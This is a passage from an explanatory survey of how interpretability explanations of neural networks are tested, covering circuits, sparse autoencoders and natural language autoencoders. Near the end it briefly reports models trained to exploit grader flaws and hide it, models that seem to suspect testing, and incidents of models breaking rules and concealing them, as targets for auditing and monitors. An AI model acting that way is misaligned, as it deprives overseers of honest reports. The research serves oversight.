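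With the task this clearly defined, the engineer may not need an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries to the model never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where ε is the smallest effect that matters, δ is the range over which the feature varies and L limits how fast the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. The cost rises steeply when features have to vary together, to about 20,000 queries for ten pixels at over 90%.

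An engineer can test for the watermark directly only if they already suspect it. Attributions are more useful earlier, for suggesting what to test, and a fair score would compare how often engineers find planted faults with and without attributions. Krishna and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists were unable to use interpretability tools effectively for debugging, so good faithfulness scores don't guarantee that attributions will help engineers find faults.

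Blanking out the watermark leaves a patch that the model may never have seen, so it is safer to also copy the watermark onto X-rays from other hospitals. If the model can recognise the hospital from either the watermark or the style of the lettering, removing only one may not change its predictions. As the asthma case shows, the test also can't establish whether relying on a feature is a mistake. To find out, the engineer needs X-rays from hospitals that don't use the watermark, along with the patients' confirmed diagnoses.

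## Testing explanations of a neural network's internal workings

The engineer with the X-ray model can find out whether the watermark matters without knowing how the network detects it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know how, so they try to describe, in terms a person can follow, the steps a network takes from input to output.

Researchers can run a network on any input, record every number inside it, and delete or change its parts. An explanation of what a part does implies what should happen when researchers change that part, so they can test the explanation by making the change and observing the result.

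*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a well-known test of this kind. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that an internal feature for Texas became active before the model produced "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had misread the feature, the swap would probably have failed.

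### Circuits

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted values from the layer before and applies a simple function to the total. A circuit is a subset of the neurons and connections that supposedly carries out a particular task. The usual first test is to run the circuit on its own and compare its output with the whole network's. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define

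circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree)/(all inputs tested).

A small example shows what this test can miss. Suppose a network takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function XOR. The network has four neurons,

h₁ = max(0, a + b), h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), h₃ = max(0, a − b), h₄ = max(0, b − a),

and its output is ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(h₃ + h₄), which counts as "yes" if it is above 0.25.

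| a, b | h₁ − 2h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a researcher deletes h₃ and h₄, the output for a "yes" falls from 1 to 0.5, which is still above the cutoff. The circuit of h₁ and h₂ therefore has zero error. The circuit of h₃ and h₄ also has zero error, but it works differently. The first circuit checks that at least one input is on, but not both, while the second checks for a without b, or b without a. A researcher who found only one of these circuits would measure no error, despite missing half of the mechanism.

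Intervening on the whole network shows that the first account is incomplete. Suppose the network runs on (1, 0), but h₁ is replaced with 0, its value on (0, 0). According to the first account, the network should now respond as if neither input were on and output "no". But h₃ is still 1, the output is 0.5, and the answer stays "yes". An explanation's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps whose result it predicts correctly. This is a stricter test than circuit error because the rest of the network is still running.

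### Incompatible explanations with perfect scores

Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation can pass these tests. They trained a small network to compute XOR. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, it was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 with zero error.

For each of the 85 circuits, they searched for ways to read the neurons as logic gates such that the gates in one layer correctly determine those in the next. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. A circuit can have many readings because a neuron's values can often be divided into "off" and "on" in more than one place. For example, h₁ above takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If the dividing line is below 1, "on" means that at least one input is on, and if it is above 1, "on" means that both are. The rest of the circuit rules out some of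 these readings, but often not all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that respond to swaps as the algorithm's variables should. They tried two of the 56 XOR algorithms they had listed. Both achieved perfect intervention accuracy, and the two fitted the network in a total of 159 different ways. So even the stricter test couldn't identify which algorithm the network uses.

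As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

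These counts probably overstate the problem for a researcher studying a language model. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so it is easy for a circuit to agree with the network on all of them. Two circuits also count as different even if they differ by a single connection. But Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why. Listing every circuit in a large model is infeasible, so a published circuit may have many alternatives that nobody has looked for.

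### Sparse autoencoders

In language models, a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. Many researchers therefore look for better units with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the activations of the first, meaning the list of numbers h at some layer. The SAE's encoder turns h into a much longer list z in which almost every entry is zero. Its decoder then rebuilds h by adding up one fixed direction d for each entry:

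h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping few entries active. Each direction is a candidate feature. A person or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "percent signs".

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can encode any new activation, so it doesn't have the difficulty that hierarchical clustering has with new data. The analyst can measure its reconstruction error on held-out text, as with PCA, and test the labels given to its features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored each label on how well it distinguished 100 passages in which the feature was active from 100 in which it wasn't. These tests don't show that the network itself computes with the features, because the SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations.

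If the features existed in the network independently of the SAE, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on a small language model, Pythia 160M. They trained both on the same text in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees or less. That is a close match in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly perpendicular.

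The first two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia shared only 42% of their features. The share was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

The unshared features' labels scored lower on average, but some of these features were still meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865, though the feature had almost nothing in common with its partner in the other SAE. Any single run therefore misses features that a researcher would find meaningful. An older SAE design with a different sparsity penalty gave more consistent features, and earlier work with smaller SAEs of that kind had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

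A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), makes these results less alarming. It estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions, while the unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In an artificial model with known features, different runs sometimes found the same subspace but described it with different directions.

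### Labels for a random network

Stability across runs is a weak test of an explanation, as it was for clusters, and so is a high score for a feature's label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores for these labels don't distinguish a trained language model from one with random weights. The random model has learned nothing, so its labels can't describe a learned computation.

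The result makes sense because text has its own structure, and even a random network responds differently to different words. An SAE could find a direction that is active on percent signs in either the trained or the random network, and "percent signs" would be an accurate label for both. The score measures only how well the label predicts when the feature is active, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the feature.

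An intervention can test that. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on subject–verb agreement. The researchers took a prompt after which the model prefers one form of the verb, and a donor prompt after which it prefers the other. They copied the values of five chosen features from the donor into the original,

h′ = h + Σ (z in donor − z in original) × d,

where the sum covers the five features, and checked whether the preferred verb changed. An edit counted as a success only if copying the same features from a control prompt left the verb alone. With a standard SAE on GPT-2, the number of successes was zero out of 512 in each of three runs. Two modified versions averaged 7% and 9%, with individual runs between 2% and 18%.

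A low score here could mean that the features play no part in choosing the verb, or that the model spreads the relevant information over more than five of them. Either way, it would show that anyone who had labelled one of these features "plural subject" and expected it to control the verb was wrong. Few tests of a clustering can refute an interpretation this clearly.

### Can several explanations be correct?

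One reply is that a complicated system can have more than one correct explanation, a view philosophers of science call explanatory pluralism. The statements "this network computes XOR" and "this network checks that at least one input is true and that both aren't true together" can both be correct, because the second only adds detail about how the network computes XOR.

Méloux and colleagues accept this point but say that it doesn't apply to their results. They had fixed the level of detail and the purpose in advance, so their rival explanations were different answers to the same question.

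Researchers can tell harmless rival explanations from real rivals by comparing what they predict for every possible intervention. If the predictions never differ, choosing between the explanations is a matter of convenience. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions. If the predictions differ for some intervention, a researcher can run that experiment. In the four-neuron network, each account correctly describes half of the neurons, but the swap of h₁ showed that each is wrong as an account of the whole network.

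Even this test is disputed, because an intervention can activate a pathway that is dormant in normal use, so that the predicted change appears for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues raised this objection against one popular search method. Wu and colleagues replied that the method's explanations still let people predict and control the model. That is enough for steering a model, but not for learning what it does without intervention.

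Whether the dependence on random seeds matters also depends on what the SAE is for. Two SAEs that describe the same subspace with different directions may summarise activations equally well. But some researchers had hoped for a complete list of a model's features, which would let them verify, for instance, that the model will never lie. A list that changes with the random seed can't support that, because the run that produced it may have missed a worrying feature.

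Researchers disagree about whether they need sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that a language model's neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes a broader version of this claim as a working hypothesis. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an early image model made sense to researchers, but he reports that 99% to 100% do in networks with later design improvements. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, but usually less well than trained classifiers for detecting harmful text. Quite different units can be used to steer a model, so successful steering doesn't identify the right unit of explanation.

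### Translating activations into text

The newest methods skip the list of features and describe an activation in ordinary English. The best known is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two adapted copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those passages and tries to recover the activation. The researchers train both together and measure

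fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error)/(average squared distance from the mean activation).

A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs for three Claude models reached values between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, explains that the text can't be checked directly against an activation because nobody knows what the activation really encodes. The method instead tests how well the activation can be reconstructed from the text.

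Šekrst and Geld object that a text can identify an activation without describing it truthfully, much as a library call number identifies one book but gives little information about its contents. The original experiments provide some evidence for this objection. When the model processed a text about Korean historical records, an NLA's explanation incorrectly described the text as referring to a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations and measured how much less accurate the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims reduced accuracy most, but deleting false claims related to the topic reduced it more than deleting unrelated false ones. A false detail can evidently help the reconstructor by indicating the right subject. The rate of false claims also stayed about the same throughout training, while reconstruction steadily improved.

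*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness of reconstruction. Suppose one explanation fits activations that are always −1 or +1, equally often, and another fits activations that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In both cases the best single guess is 0 and its average squared error is 1, so reconstruction can't reward the verbalizer for distinguishing the two. The paper's method models the full distribution of activations that fit a text. In three families of open models, it kept the gains in useful information and curbed the growth of false claims.

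Because reconstruction isn't enough, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing the NLA's text could change the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a text about even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activation. This result is better evidence, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

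The hardest claims to check are those about what a model has recognised but not written down. NLA texts, for example, sometimes say that a model suspects it is being tested. The researchers made test prompts more realistic, compared tests with real conversations, and pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with testing. The number of such texts generally rose or fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that it would change in the same way if the activation encoded only that a prompt looks artificial. The experiments show that the texts track something that differs between tests and real use, but they don't establish that it is a suspicion of being tested.

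### Scores that move apart

Researchers use many substitutes for the right answer when they test explanations, so it matters whether those substitutes agree. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a set of tests with known answers for natural language autoencoders (NLAs) of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one test, the model had been trained to keep a secret word, and the NLA's text should reveal it. In another, the model answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then one in which the square marked a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, the researchers asked it again without the square to see whether the square had caused the mistake. The NLA's text should show whether it had.

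They followed 12 training runs. Every score improved sharply over the first 100 steps, but over the next 400 the scores went separate ways:

| Measure | After the first 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Kept improving |
| Revealing a secret word | Kept improving for most of training |
| Naming a concept that researchers had injected | Kept improving for most of training |
| Detecting the influence of a hint | Flat |
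| Inferring a blog author's age group | Flat |
| Naming a plausible method for a maths problem | Declined |
| Dating a passage from an old book | Declined |

An analyst who chose the version with the best reconstruction would therefore get one that was worse at two of the tasks. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaces information that helps an auditor with information that helps the reconstructor. When they rewarded true claims throughout training, the texts became vague, so they applied the reward only briefly at the end. This improved accuracy but made the NLA less sensitive to injected concepts.

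Comparisons between tools also depend on the task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. Without access to the training data, agents could find the cause with an NLA, but SAEs didn't reliably help. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the incriminating documents, a text search did well and the NLA added nothing.

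*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma described the range of a short function wrongly in 26 of 30 attempts, but in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They collected thousands of such experiments and asked another model to predict, from the conversation alone, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Then they let it consult an SAE, an NLA or a third tool that answers questions about activations. None of the three tools improved its predictions. This held for both target models and for predictors from three companies.

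The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but the NLA texts included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses these texts to explain why a model did something. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because using them would have come close to running the experiment itself, so the result doesn't count against interventions. The same kinds of tools did help in earlier auditing games, where researchers had trained a model to hide something specific.

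### Priorities in late 2026

The largest interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions for complete explanations. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to understand a network fully by breaking it into interpretable components, but it now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to read their activations. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but the team doesn't consider such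 tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

Some of this work is easier to validate than a claim about the true mechanism. A monitor that flags misconduct makes predictions, and its operators can count false alarms and missed cases when someone later establishes what the model did. The team also investigates incidents in which models broke rules or tried to hide what they had done. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator can rerun the model with an altered prompt or activation to see what would have changed its behaviour, but has no record of its thoughts to compare with the translated text.
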